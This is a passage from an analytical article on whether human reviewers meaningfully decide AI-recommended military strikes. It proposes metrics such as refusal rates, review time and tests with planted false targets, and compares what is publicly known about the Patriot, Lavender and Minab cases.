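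To defend the parity claim, its supporters would need to show that Central Command used review times or staffing levels designed for a war with an evenly matched opponent such as China. The Pentagon could check this in its planning documents. The closest public evidence is the Patriot inquiries, which concern a defensive weapon in a different war.

### Signs that a person is deciding

The simplest sign of whether reviewers still decide is how often they refuse. In the earlier example, they refused 4 percent of recommendations when they had 14 minutes and 1 percent when they had 86 seconds. A low rate can also mean that the software is very good, so it needs to be compared with how many recommendations were wrong. An army could test this by secretly adding 100 known false targets to the list, with a safeguard to prevent any real strike on them. If reviewers approved 80 of them, their approval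 would be close to nominal, even if they all felt they were deciding freely.

Reviewers also need a minimum amount of time for each decision, since they can't examine much evidence in twenty seconds. But extra time helps little if they can only reread an outdated record. They therefore need access to raw evidence, such as recent photographs or the original intercepts, and the authority to delay a strike while they examine it. Even then they will sometimes be wrong, as Ramos was in Afghanistan, but he could take responsibility for his mistake because he had actually made the decision.

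| | Patriot, 2003 | Lavender | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | not public | not public | not public |
| Time per decision | about a minute for the Tornado, from an official inquiry | about 20 seconds, alleged by officers | list work took minutes, according to unnamed officials; no figure for this target |
| Evidence available to reviewers | described in official inquiries | disputed | outdated record, according to unnamed officials |
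| Results with planted false targets | not public | not public | not public |

Governments have said a little more about whether AI was involved at all. In 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the US military's first public statement of this kind about individual strikes. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has since said that people make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. His statement is consistent with either row of the reviewer table.

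The public accuracy figures are also too old to be much help. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but AI has improved greatly since then. In any case, the test measured object recognition, whereas the Minab error came from an outdated record.

Human Rights Watch (2026) has called for immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force and a moratorium on using AI as a basis for targeting decisions. An army could reasonably refuse to publish its target files during a war, but it would help an enemy much less by publishing its overall refusal rate, its median review time and the share of planted false targets its reviewers caught.
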